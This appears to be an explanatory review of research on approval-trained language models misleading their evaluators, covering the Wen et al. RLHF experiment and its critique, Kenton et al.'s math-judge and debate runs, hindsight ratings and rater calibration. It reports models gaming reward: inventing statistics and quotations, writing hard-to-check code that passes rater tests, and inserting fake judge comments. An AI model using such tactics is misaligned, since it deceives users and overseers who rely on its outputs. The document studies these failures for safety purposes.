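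Inventing a statistic is manipulation under the definition used earlier. Greater consistency is harder to classify, because an argument that doesn't contradict itself is normally a better one. A model that learned only to be consistent would also have become more convincing when its answers were right.

In programming, the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. In one case, the rater accepted a program from the trained model that passed 26.8% of the official tests and rejected one from the starting model that passed 58.3%. The trained model wrote more tangled code, with fewer separate functions and more branching, so raters gave up on following the logic and relied on their tests. It also avoided a kind of mistake raters had learned to look for, such as reading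 past the end of a list.

Much of this follows from the reward, which the model earns by passing the two easiest tests, whether or not its program handles difficult inputs. Raters also write easy tests, so a program that fails on difficult inputs can still fool them. The model can learn to write such programs without any concept of a rater. The programming experiment clearly shows how a proxy passes on people's weaknesses, although Wen and colleagues built those weaknesses into the proxy on purpose.

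Wen and colleagues tested whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could detect such outputs. It did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained programming model, probably because nothing in the training required the model to represent its errors as errors. A similar probe had almost perfectly identified the bad outputs of a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when given a hidden cue.

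### What happened when the model could read the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who had planned to build on the experiment, reran the reading task with the Arena reward. They reproduced the basic pattern of rising reward and slipping accuracy, but also found that each of their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Wen and colleagues had not known that the starting model they released already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

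Chandna and colleagues found the explanation in the training code, which cut each story off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o answered no for 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples. GPT-4o can make mistakes, but it answered 95% and 92% of the questions correctly from the full stories, so these estimates should be roughly right. Without the relevant text, a model can do little better than guess between the two answers, which is right half the time, and then improve its argument for the one it picked.

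The reward model could not correct this because it never saw the story. When Chandna and colleagues asked about that, the original paper's first author replied that the human judges in the debate experiments by Khan and colleagues hadn't seen the whole story either. But those judges had a tool that marked which quotations came from the text, and in some conditions they also heard an opposing speaker. The reward model had neither. Chandna and colleagues add that the original paper never mentions these features. That is slightly too strong, because a table in its appendix lists the reward model's inputs, and the story is not among them. But the paper's text calls the training a standard RLHF pipeline, and few readers would have inferred the omission from the table.

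Wen and colleagues' own results may weaken this criticism, because the reading model's accuracy rose when they trained it directly on correctness. If that run used the same shortened stories, the model still learned something about which answers were right, perhaps from the 12% of questions it could answer or from clues in the wording of the options. The models trained on approval did not learn this, which would mean that the problem came at least partly from the reward and not only from the missing text.

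#### The corrected run

Chandna and colleagues then trained a model, giving both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. An appendix to the critique describes the new training curve as rising from 36% to 70%, so the starting point is less certain than the end point. Reward rose along with accuracy, unlike in the original experiment.

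However, they had changed more than the story. Llama 2 has a context limit of 4,096 tokens, so they switched to Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. The new instructions describe a system that marks whether each quotation matches the story, which would greatly reduce the reward for invented quotations.

To separate the effects of these changes, they ran an ablation, which removes one component to see what it contributed. They kept Llama 3.1 and the new prompts, but cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so nearly all of the gain in the corrected run came from access to the story. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. They did not have the computing power to find out whether the new base model or the new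 prompts had removed it. Each run used eight high-end processors for about three days.

This result undercuts their summary's claim that the missing information alone caused the reward hacking. With the information missing again, there was no reward hacking by their definition. They take this as a sign that the original finding is fragile, since a different base model or slightly more realistic prompts were enough to remove it. That seems fair, but their definition is hard to meet for a model that starts near chance, because its accuracy has little room to fall. A model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays at 50% is still learning to seem correct without becoming more accurate, which was the original worry.

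#### What the corrected run leaves open

The most important gap is that no human rater saw any of the new outputs. Chandna and colleagues argue that a model has to exploit its reward model before it can fool people, and Wen and colleagues make a similar argument. But whether raters miss more errors depends on the wrong answers, and 28% of the answers were still wrong. Training could have made these more convincing even while it reduced their number.

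Suppose raters accepted wrong answers at the rates Wen and colleagues measured for the Arena reward, 46.7% before training and 70.2% after. With accuracy rising from 49% to 72%, accepted errors would fall from about 24% of all answers to about 20%. Users would be somewhat better off overall, but they would be much more likely to believe a wrong answer when they saw one. The corrected run is consistent with this outcome, but also with raters catching errors as well as they did before training.

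It also covers only one of the three setups. Chandna and colleagues expect the task-specific reward to have the same problem, because its reward model was also trained without the story, but they did not test this. In programming they found milder faults. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each answer to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. They write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. The 18-point rise in the false positive rate for programming has therefore held up fairly well against the criticism, although it depends on ten raters and on a reward that copied their habits.

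Besides defending the missing story as realistic, Wen and co-authors replied that their study was a "model organism", a system built with known flaws so that researchers can observe the consequences. They also called intentionality a spectrum and accepted that people may disagree about where to draw the line, but maintained that the deception was unintended. Calling the study a model organism concedes a good deal, because the original paper's importance came largely from the contrast it drew with studies that induce misleading behaviour by non-standard means. As a model organism, the study shows that approval training *can* make people miss more errors when neither the model nor the reward has access to the truth, but not how often this happens in ordinary RLHF.

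### An experiment with nothing withheld

Kenton and colleagues investigated the same worry using competition-style mathematics problems. Each problem contained everything needed to answer it, and both the model in training and its judge read it in full. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. This setup was meant to imitate a supervisor overseeing a more capable model. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of votes in favour.

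With a single speaker, accuracy on new problems climbed to a peak of 72.6% and then declined while the reward continued to rise. The judge's verdicts also tracked the truth less and less. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepted, FP the number of incorrect solutions it accepted, TN the number of incorrect solutions it rejected, and FN the number of correct solutions it rejected. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. A fall in the coefficient doesn't show whether the judge lost sensitivity, because the coefficient can also fall when only the judge's threshold for accepting solutions shifts.

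The experiment does show that the effect can occur without missing information, since the judge had the whole problem and lacked only the ability to check every solution reliably. Accuracy rose first and fell later, as if the model had learned the available mathematics before it learned to persuade. The corrected run by Chandna and colleagues ended while reward and accuracy were both still higher than at the start. In a longer run, accuracy might have kept rising or might have fallen in the same way.

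The model used cruder tactics than inventing statistics. It began to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or from an absent opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained these comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. It also adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes declared the problem flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although the judge itself never changed. By contrast, the human raters in the programming task had spent slightly longer on harder outputs.

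Persuasion also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematics did. When the model trained on verified answers, it earned much higher reward on the problems it had practised than on unseen ones. The difference was much smaller when the judge's verdicts were the reward. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weakness in the judge may work on almost any question, whereas a mathematical skill helps only with some. If human raters have similar weaknesses, a few questions they can't check may be enough to teach a model habits that it then uses everywhere.

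In a preliminary test, they also showed the judge two solutions and asked for the better one, which is closer to how RLHF usually collects ratings. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than before, because the judge chose on grounds other than correctness. They had hoped that seeing a correct solution would make the errors in an incorrect one easier to spot.

#### Adding a critic

In the debate version, one copy of the model, Alice, wrote a solution and another, Bob, criticised it before the judge voted. The copies learned together, and if Alice received a reward of r, Bob received 1 − r, so Bob gained whenever the judge rejected a solution. The correlation between the judge's votes and the truth stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy remained near its peak instead of falling.

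| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, single speaker | 72.6% |
| Judge's verdict, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers as the reward | 77.3% |

The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the difference between training on a judge's verdict and training on the truth. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they warn that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The 2-point gain matters less than the stability, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training there.

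The result depended on keeping critiques short. Without a limit, Bob's critiques kept growing until he won on almost every problem, since the judge tended to believe whoever wrote more. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this but left no room to explain a subtle error. Even at 150 words, Bob used bold type and emphatic language, and he occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues think a model that learns through debate will exploit its judge unless developers restrain the players. They cite a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy rose but the critic deceived the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues say a key difference is that the model in that study could already solve most of its easier problems before training. They think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken the model artificially by limiting the length of its reasoning.

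Even with the limits, Bob, the critic, wasn't particularly honest. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded anything, because conceding earned him no reward. He pointed to steps that Alice had really skipped, but also quibbled about the wording of problems. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words, Bob made up quotations and accused Alice of misreading the question. Letting Alice reply to him helped this weaker judge, and accuracy nearly matched the normal judge's with a critic alone. Bob protected the judge by giving Alice a reason to avoid errors, even though many of his arguments were bad.

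#### What an AI judge shows about people

Because the judge was frozen, Kenton and colleagues could attribute its decline to the outputs alone. They could also measure its performance throughout training, whereas Wen and colleagues could collect human verdicts only before and after. The result applies directly to developers who already use AI models as judges.

This experiment is a much weaker guide to human raters. The judge and the model it assessed had similar designs and training data, and Kenton and colleagues warn that the gap between people and a far more capable AI may lead to different kinds of failure. A person would probably notice a fake verdict from the judge in a solution, but might still believe a fabricated study. People could also be easier to mislead than a model when checking 3,000 words of algebra, because they get tired and run out of time. Experimenters could test human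 raters by saving outputs from several points in a similar training run, mixing them, and asking people to judge them without knowing which came later.

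## Do ratings change when the rater learns the outcome?

Ratings can fall sharply once people learn what an AI's advice led to. Liang and colleagues asked shoppers to rate a chatbot trained on immediate approval, and the average rating fell from 3.74 out of 5 to 2.65 after the shoppers learned whether their purchase met their needs. Ratings of a similar chatbot trained on hindsight ratings barely changed. Such a fall can show that raters had a false impression, but people also mark down good advice that turns out badly, and some never recognise a bad outcome as one. The way researchers collect the ratings therefore matters a lot.

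### Two ways to run the comparison

In one design, the same person rates twice, first right after reading the output and again after learning the outcome. The researchers compare each rater only with themselves, so it doesn't matter that some people are more generous than others, and a fairly small sample may be enough. However, the first rating can influence the second. Some raters will repeat it to seem consistent, and others will guess that the experimenter expects a change.

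Ratings can also change over time. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch et al., 2026) reports a five-day trial in which 992 people discussed relationships with an AI. Their views of the AI's usefulness and competence changed mainly through repeated use, and much less because the AI had personal information about them. If raters learn the outcome a week later and have kept using the system, part of any change in their ratings may be unrelated to the outcome.

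The alternative is to randomly assign raters to learn the outcome or not, and have everyone rate once. Nobody then has an earlier rating to defend, and the passage of time affects both groups equally if they rate at the same point. This design needs a larger sample because the groups will differ somewhat by chance. It also measures only the average effect of learning the outcome, so it can't identify which raters would have changed their minds.

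Having the same person rate a decision twice, once with a good result and once with a bad one, probably hides part of the result's effect on ratings. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, had 20 students rate medical decisions this way. The students gave both versions the same rating in 46% of pairs, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated part of the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one result. The result shifted ratings by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original, though the two studies calculated these figures differently and recruited different kinds of people.

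Researchers can also combine either design with a comparison between two models:

excess fall = (immediate − hindsight rating, tested model) − (immediate − hindsight rating, comparison model)

Anything that lowers all second ratings equally, such as boredom, then cancels out.

In every version, the outcome has to come from a source the AI doesn't control. If a shopping assistant also wrote the delivery report, it could get a good hindsight rating by praising the television again. When researchers simulate outcomes with a language model, they can prevent this by leaving the assistant's conversation out of the simulator's prompt.

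### The shopping experiment

#### How the models learned

Liang and colleagues built three advice tasks, in which a customer chose a product, a restaurant or an online course. Each case had three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot had the full table of features, but the customer had to ask about them. Some entries read "not specified", so the honest answer was sometimes that the information wasn't available. The customer had a firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and in some cases also wanted the lowest price.

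A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, simulated the customers. It consulted the chatbots of two competing stores, chose what to buy, if anything, and indicated which store had served it better. For immediate feedback, it gave this preference before receiving any information about the outcome of the purchase. For "partial hindsight", the researchers first told it whether the product it had chosen met the requirement. They collected 11,000 such comparisons for each task and used 10,000 of them to train small chatbots based on Llama 2 and Llama 3. They trained some chatbots with a reward model, as in standard RLHF, and others directly on the preferences.

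To measure how well customers really did, the researchers defined a true utility U:

- U = 0 if the customer bought nothing
- U = −1 if the product did not meet the requirement
- U = lowest price of any suitable product ÷ price paid, if it did

With immediate feedback and a reward model, the Llama 2 shopping chatbot ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility was −0.71, and most of the simulated customers had bought the wrong thing. With partial hindsight, satisfaction was only 0.41, but utility rose to 0.18. Utility still reached 0.12 when the chatbot's own, much weaker base model simulated the outcomes, so even a less accurate simulator helped, as the theory behind hindsight ratings predicts.

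#### What human shoppers thought

For the human study, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online and gave each one of ten shopping scenarios. Half talked to a Llama 3 chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half to one trained on partial hindsight. Participants could ask about the feature they needed and the price. They then bought a product or left, and rated the chatbot. Next, buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

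| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who saw only the first row would have thought the chatbots were equally good. If the buyers who got what they needed paid close to the lowest suitable price, the averages and their spread suggest that roughly half of the first chatbot's customers bought a product that lacked what they needed, compared with perhaps a tenth of the second's. Immediate ratings of the second chatbot were detectably related to how well its customers did (p = 0.0005), but those of the first were not (p = 0.47).

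The excess fall is 1.11 points, more than four times its standard error if all the ratings are independent. They are not fully independent, because the chatbots' replies were written in advance and everyone in a given scenario received the same ones. The hundred people who rated each chatbot therefore judged its behaviour in only ten situations. The result is strong evidence about those ten situations but weaker evidence about how the chatbots behave in general. The simulations, which used a test set of 1,200 cases, produced an effect in the same direction, although their customers were simulated too.

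Luck played no part in this experiment. Whether a television has 8K resolution is a fixed fact, and the information given to the chatbot either stated it or clearly left it out. So the shoppers were not blaming sound advice for an unforeseeable result. This makes the fall in their ratings unusually easy to interpret, but luck affects the results of most advice that people care about.

#### What the second rating missed

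People who bought nothing received no new information before they rated again. An honest chatbot will sometimes tell customers that nothing suits them, so the hindsight-trained chatbot's ratings may have stayed steady partly because some of its customers never learned an outcome.

Buyers learned about only one product, the one they chose. In a failure case that Liang and colleagues describe, a simulated customer needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot says only the $950 model has them, but a $770 model does too. The customer buys the expensive one, finds the racks adjust, and has no reason to lower the rating, although true utility is only 0.81. The chatbot couldn't control what the customer found out after the purchase, but it had influenced which dishwasher they bought. Showing raters the facts about every option would solve this, and the researchers tried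 a version with complete information in simulation, but outside an experiment people rarely find out how the option they rejected would have turned out.

### Ratings of real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a similar pattern among users of the chatbot Claude. They had a language model screen 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 for three kinds of risk. Claude might distort a user's beliefs, for instance by confirming a delusion. It might make a moral judgment for the user, such as declaring a partner toxic. It might also take over a personal action, such as writing a breakup message that the user sends unchanged. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations.

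The approval figures come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs up than average. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across all subjects people discussed.

Nobody rated alternative replies to the same messages, so these ratings don't show that users would have disliked a more careful reply. Users had often asked for what they got, with questions like "am I wrong?" or "what should I say?", and people tend to approve of getting what they asked for. The approval also may not carry over into training. Sharma and colleagues used 360 artificial prompts designed to invite risky replies to test a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. Choosing the replies that this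 model scored highest didn't make risky replies much more or less common.

#### Did approval fall after people acted?

Some of the rated conversations showed signs that the harm had happened. Users seemed to have adopted a moral judgment that wasn't their own, or to have acted against their values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had drafted. The share of thumbs up in these conversations was well below average. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes this as a reversal, in which users like such exchanges in the moment but tend to rate them poorly once they appear to have acted on them.

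The evidence for a reversal is weaker than this suggests. The screening model identified such cases partly by expressions of regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition", and a user who writes that to a chatbot is unlikely to give it a thumbs up. The low approval therefore results partly from how the cases were selected, and Sharma and colleagues themselves attribute it to the regret markers. The comparison is also between different conversations, and no user rated the same advice before and after acting on it, so the data can't show that anyone's opinion changed.

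#### Users who went on believing

The one exception was that approval stayed above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them. Selection affects this result too, because grateful remarks like "you've opened my eyes" were among the signs of a newly adopted belief. But according to the summaries of these conversations, users had gone on to end relationships, lose money or get into legal trouble, and most still expressed belief rather than regret.

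Hindsight fails as a test when a chatbot has shaped the beliefs that the user relies on to interpret the outcome, even if it didn't control the outcome itself. Hindsight works for the shopper, who has a clear requirement and learns from the experimenter that the television doesn't meet it. But a user whom a chatbot has convinced of a conspiracy may take a friend's anger as further proof that the friend was involved.

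A rating that stays the same after the user learns the outcome can therefore mean that the advice was good or that the user is still misled. To tell these apart, researchers need a measure of the outcome that doesn't depend on the user's opinion, like true utility in the shopping task. Without one, someone who never spoke to the AI could judge the result, though an outsider may know too little about the user's life to judge it well.

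### Trials that follow people who took advice

Randomised trials avoid some of these problems, because the researchers decide who gets the advice and then contact everyone again. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, did this with 2,302 people in the UK. Most discussed a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the advice group said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had also received suggestions from the chatbot.

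The researchers also asked whether the advice had made people feel better, which is a kind of hindsight rating. People who had followed their advice gave ratings about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had not. The difference was just as large in the control group, who had only talked about hobbies, so it is not good evidence that the advice worked. Standard questionnaires about mood and well-being showed that discussing a personal problem left people slightly worse off than the control group immediately afterwards and no different at the follow-up.

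Hindsight ratings can be too generous as well as too harsh. People who act on a suggestion may feel better because they were ready to change something anyway, or may say they feel better because they think the researchers expect it. Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, we can't tell whether both conversations helped a little or neither did. The trial also relied on people's own reports of what they had done and how they felt, whereas the shopping experiment verified outcomes. A stronger trial would collect ratings immediately and again at the follow-up, and compare both with something the researchers can check, such as whether a job applicant got an interview.

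### When good advice turns out badly

When an outcome depends partly on chance, a fall in ratings is harder to interpret. Baron and Hershey's students rated several decisions, including a physician's choice to perform heart surgery that would relieve a patient's pain and add five years to their life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. They knew the odds in both cases, so the result added no information about the quality of the decision. The tendency to judge a decision by its result in this way is called *outcome bias*.

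Warning people about outcome bias may not be enough. Aiyer and colleagues found an effect of 0.64 standard deviations even among participants who said that outcomes should not count. The effect also appears in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from over 2,000 people, where the average rating was 1.66 after a success and 0.88 after a death. In the dataset's version, the failed operation carried a 2% risk of death and the successful one an 8% risk, so people gave the better decision the lower rating.

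A rater who changes a rating after learning the outcome isn't necessarily biased. Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome is legitimate evidence when the decision-maker knew things the rater did not, especially if the decision-maker had a reason to deceive evaluators. Both conditions can hold for an AI trained on approval. Suppose half of a system's advice is misleading, and that misleading advice turns out badly 70% of the time and honest advice 20% of the time. After a bad outcome, the probability that the advice was misleading rises from 50% to about 78%. After a good outcome, it falls to about 27%. A reasonable rater should adjust the rating in both cases, but should not treat the outcome as proof.

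Researchers can measure how much of the adjustment is bias by giving all raters the information that the AI had and revealing the outcome to a random half. Those raters can't learn anything more from the outcome about what the AI was hiding, so any difference between the two halves' ratings is outcome bias. Comparing two models also helps if both give advice on equally risky matters, because bad luck then lowers the ratings of both.

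A more radical solution is to choose tasks in which luck can't affect which option was better. In Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, investors choose between two funds that follow the same imaginary market index but charge different fees. An investor who pays in x per period receives

final value = (x − β) × (1 − α) × market growth factor

where β is the fee on each purchase and α is the share that the provider takes at the end. Suppose someone invests 100 per period, and one fund charges 1 per purchase and 5% at the end, while the other charges 4 per purchase and 1% at the end. The first two terms come to 94.05 for one fund and 95.04 for the other. The second fund therefore pays about 1% more whether the market soars or crashes. An investor who took good advice may still lose money, but researchers can tell that the advice was good without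 waiting to see what the market does.

Greubel and colleagues used this design to study investors' choices rather than their ratings. Their chatbot raised the share of investors who picked the better fund by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered the share by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Having investors rate the chatbot before and after they see their returns would show how much market performance affects their ratings. A third rating, after they learn which fund was better, would show how much the quality of the advice affects them.

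### Faulty memories and missing raters

Asking people afterwards what they had expected doesn't work well. Baron and Hershey describe an experiment, published in 1975 by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, in which people who knew how a story ended estimated how likely that ending would have seemed to someone who didn't know. They gave higher probabilities than people who really didn't know. This is *hindsight bias*, which distorts people's memory of how likely an outcome seemed, whereas outcome bias distorts their judgment of the decision. A disappointed user may sincerely report having had doubts from the start, which makes the original approval look less mistaken than it was.

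Researchers can avoid relying on memory by recording the rating, and preferably the rater's probability that the advice will work, before anyone learns the outcome. Liang and colleagues recorded the first rating this way. But raters may then stick to their recorded answer, as Baron and Hershey's students did. To check for this, a study could have a random half of its participants skip the first rating. If their later ratings match those of the people who rated twice, giving the first rating did not affect the second.

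Missing raters are a bigger problem outside experiments. Users choose whether to click thumbs up or thumbs down, and Anthropic notes that they are more likely to do so for unusually good or bad conversations. People who acted on advice and regretted it may never return to the chat. If 1% of users rate a system and 80% of those approve, the share of all users who would approve could be anywhere from 0.8% to 99.8%.

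Following up with everyone who received the advice narrows this range a great deal. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, about 95% of participants came back, with no sign that people dropped out of some groups more than others. If none of the missing participants had followed the AI's advice, the true share of the advice group who followed it would be about 72% instead of 75.6%. If all of them had, it would be about 77%. This calculation doesn't correct for inaccurate answers from those who returned.

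## Does raters' confidence drift away from their accuracy?

In several experiments, raters' confidence drifted away from their accuracy. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found that people's confidence matched their accuracy less well after a single AI adviser argued with them about COVID-19. Recchia and colleagues found that people became more confident in an AI's wrong answers after spending about 20 minutes checking them. But nobody had told that AI to mislead anyone, so rising confidence in wrong answers is weaker evidence of manipulation than it may seem.

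### Measuring the match between confidence and accuracy

A rater is well *calibrated* if the answers they give 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level of confidence. The *Brier score* measures how far stated probabilities fall from what turned out to be true:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − result)²

The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better.

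Suppose a rater states 90% confidence on ten answers and gets six right. Each right answer contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one contributes 0.9² = 0.81, so the average score is 0.33. This is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can score by saying 50% every time. If the rater had stated 60% on the same ten answers, the score would have been 0.24.

When a rater states the same confidence c on every answer and a share a of the answers are right, the score has two parts:

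Brier score = (c − a)² + a(1 − a)

In the example, these are 0.09 and 0.24. Only the 0.09 comes from overconfidence. The 0.24 depends on accuracy alone, so a Brier score can get worse just because raters make more mistakes, even if they lower their confidence to match.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) leaves accuracy out and measures only the mismatch. Researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 80% to 90%, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

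ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin × |accuracy − average confidence|)

The rater in the example has an ECE of 0.30 when stating 90% and 0 when stating 60%. However, a rater who says 60% about everything has no idea which six answers are right, so a perfect ECE doesn't show that a rater can tell right from wrong. ECE also doesn't show whether raters are overconfident or underconfident.

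Confidence drift has a direction, and it concerns change:

drift = change in average confidence − change in accuracy

Drift is the change in a rater's confidence minus the change in their accuracy. If confidence rises from 60% to 75% while accuracy stays at 60%, the drift is 15 points. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that people were no more accurate after hearing from a lone adviser (49%) than before (51%), so any confidence they gained would count as drift.

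### When to ask for confidence, and how to pay for it

If researchers measure raters' confidence only after showing them the AI's output, they can't tell whether the AI made the raters overconfident or they already were. Adding a rating beforehand solves this, but two ratings may still be too few. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to find the missing panel in visual puzzles. The participants answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then its explanation. They knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time.

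| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate, but their confidence rose only with the explanation, which didn't improve their accuracy. Comparing only the first and last columns would miss this, because accuracy and confidence both rise between them. The sample was small, and a five-point scale can't yield a Brier score, because a 4 doesn't stand for any particular probability. Explanations do sometimes improve accuracy. When Cohen and colleagues used questions from a law school admission test, people who saw the AI's explanations got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers.

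The most useful rating for detecting lasting harm is another one collected after raters have checked the answer themselves. If an AI's argument has made someone too confident, looking up the facts should lower their confidence. If it doesn't, independent checking protects raters less than developers may assume.

People may also become more confident just because they have spent longer on a question, so researchers need a comparison group that gets no AI advice. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) included one and found that confidence rose more from before to after the task among people who received AI advice than among those who did not.

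#### Paying for honest probabilities

Raters also need a reason to report what they really believe. If a rater thinks an answer has a probability q of being right but states p, the Brier score they should expect is

expected score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p equals q. Statisticians call a rule with this property a *proper scoring rule*. Suppose a study pays $10 per answer, minus $10 times the squared error. A rater who is 60% sure can expect $7.60 for saying so and only $6.00 for claiming to be certain.

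The bonus scheme that Wen and colleagues used for programming did the opposite. A correct verdict earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75% confidence, while a wrong one earned $1 at full confidence and $2 at 75%. Answering "not sure" earned $2. A rater with probability q of being right could therefore expect 1 + 8q dollars for claiming full confidence and 2 + 2q for claiming 75%, so full confidence paid better whenever q was above one in six. Even a rater who was guessing, and so right half the time, could expect $5 for claiming full confidence, $3 for claiming 75% and $2 for answering "not sure".

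After the model was trained, raters judging answers to reading questions approved more wrong ones with full confidence, while programmers approved more wrong programs mainly with 75% confidence. The payments don't explain this increase, because they were the same for both versions of the model. But the ratings don't measure how far confidence exceeded accuracy. For reading questions, raters earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 otherwise, whatever confidence they stated. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage people from choosing 50%, and they warn against treating the confidence ratings as true probabilities.

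*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* used a proper scoring rule. Judges questioned one or two speakers about a story that the judges could not read. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round they requested. Before the length penalty, a judge who gave the right answer a 50% chance lost 1 point, and one who gave it a 1% chance lost 6.6. The screen showed judges what they would score whichever answer was correct. Judges earned an hourly wage, and the score affected only their place on a leaderboard, so the incentive to report their confidence honestly was probably weak.

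### Confidence that rose during fact-checking

Recchia and colleagues recorded confidence at all three points. They recruited 106 UK freelancers, who each answered 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, participants first set a slider to show how likely they thought each option was to be correct. They then read an answer and argument from a version of GPT-4 and set the slider again. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using chatbots, and set the slider a last time. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%, and participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

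Half the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written for checking its answer. The list didn't help. Participants who had it got 73% of answers right and those without it got 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

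In both groups, participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after they read it and again after they did their own research. It rose even when the answer was wrong, though less than when it was right. As a rough estimate from the published averages for the group without the list, a participant who started at 50% confidence would have ended at about 88% for GPT-4's right answers and about 78% for its wrong ones. The research helped people somewhat in telling right answers from wrong ones, but not enough to make them doubt the wrong ones.

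Raters can reasonably become somewhat more confident in an answer when a search finds nothing against it. Suppose a rater gives the AI's answer a 75% chance of being right. If the answer is wrong, a search will expose it 30% of the time, and if it is right, a search never turns up anything against it. A rater who finds nothing should then raise their confidence to about 81%, which will happen for 70% of wrong answers. For the other 30%, confidence should fall to zero, so average confidence in wrong answers should drop from 75% to about 57%. In the experiment this average rose, so either the participants gave too much weight to finding nothing, or they found evidence against the answer and didn't recognise it.

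Their own explanations suggest that they gave too much weight to finding no evidence against an answer. One participant, who had found nothing that disputed a wrong answer, wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Recchia and colleagues attribute the pattern to confirmation bias. They think that once people had seen GPT-4's answer, they became more confident in it whenever they found support for any of its claims, including claims that had little to do with whether the conclusion was right. Another participant admitted to not understanding a legal question and went with GPT-4 because it was usually right. Such deference becomes automation bias if it leads people to ignore evidence against the machine, but it may be sensible for someone who has found no such evidence.

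The timing of the ratings helps to separate deference from confirmation bias. Deference should show up mostly as a jump between the first and second ratings, when people see the AI's answer. Confirmation bias should show up between the second and third, when they do their research. However, some participants may have reacted too little to GPT-4's answer at first and caught up later, which would produce the same rise during research even if they searched without bias. A stronger test would have half the participants do their research before they see the AI's answer. If that half found more of the AI's mistakes than the other half, seeing the answer first must have distorted the search.

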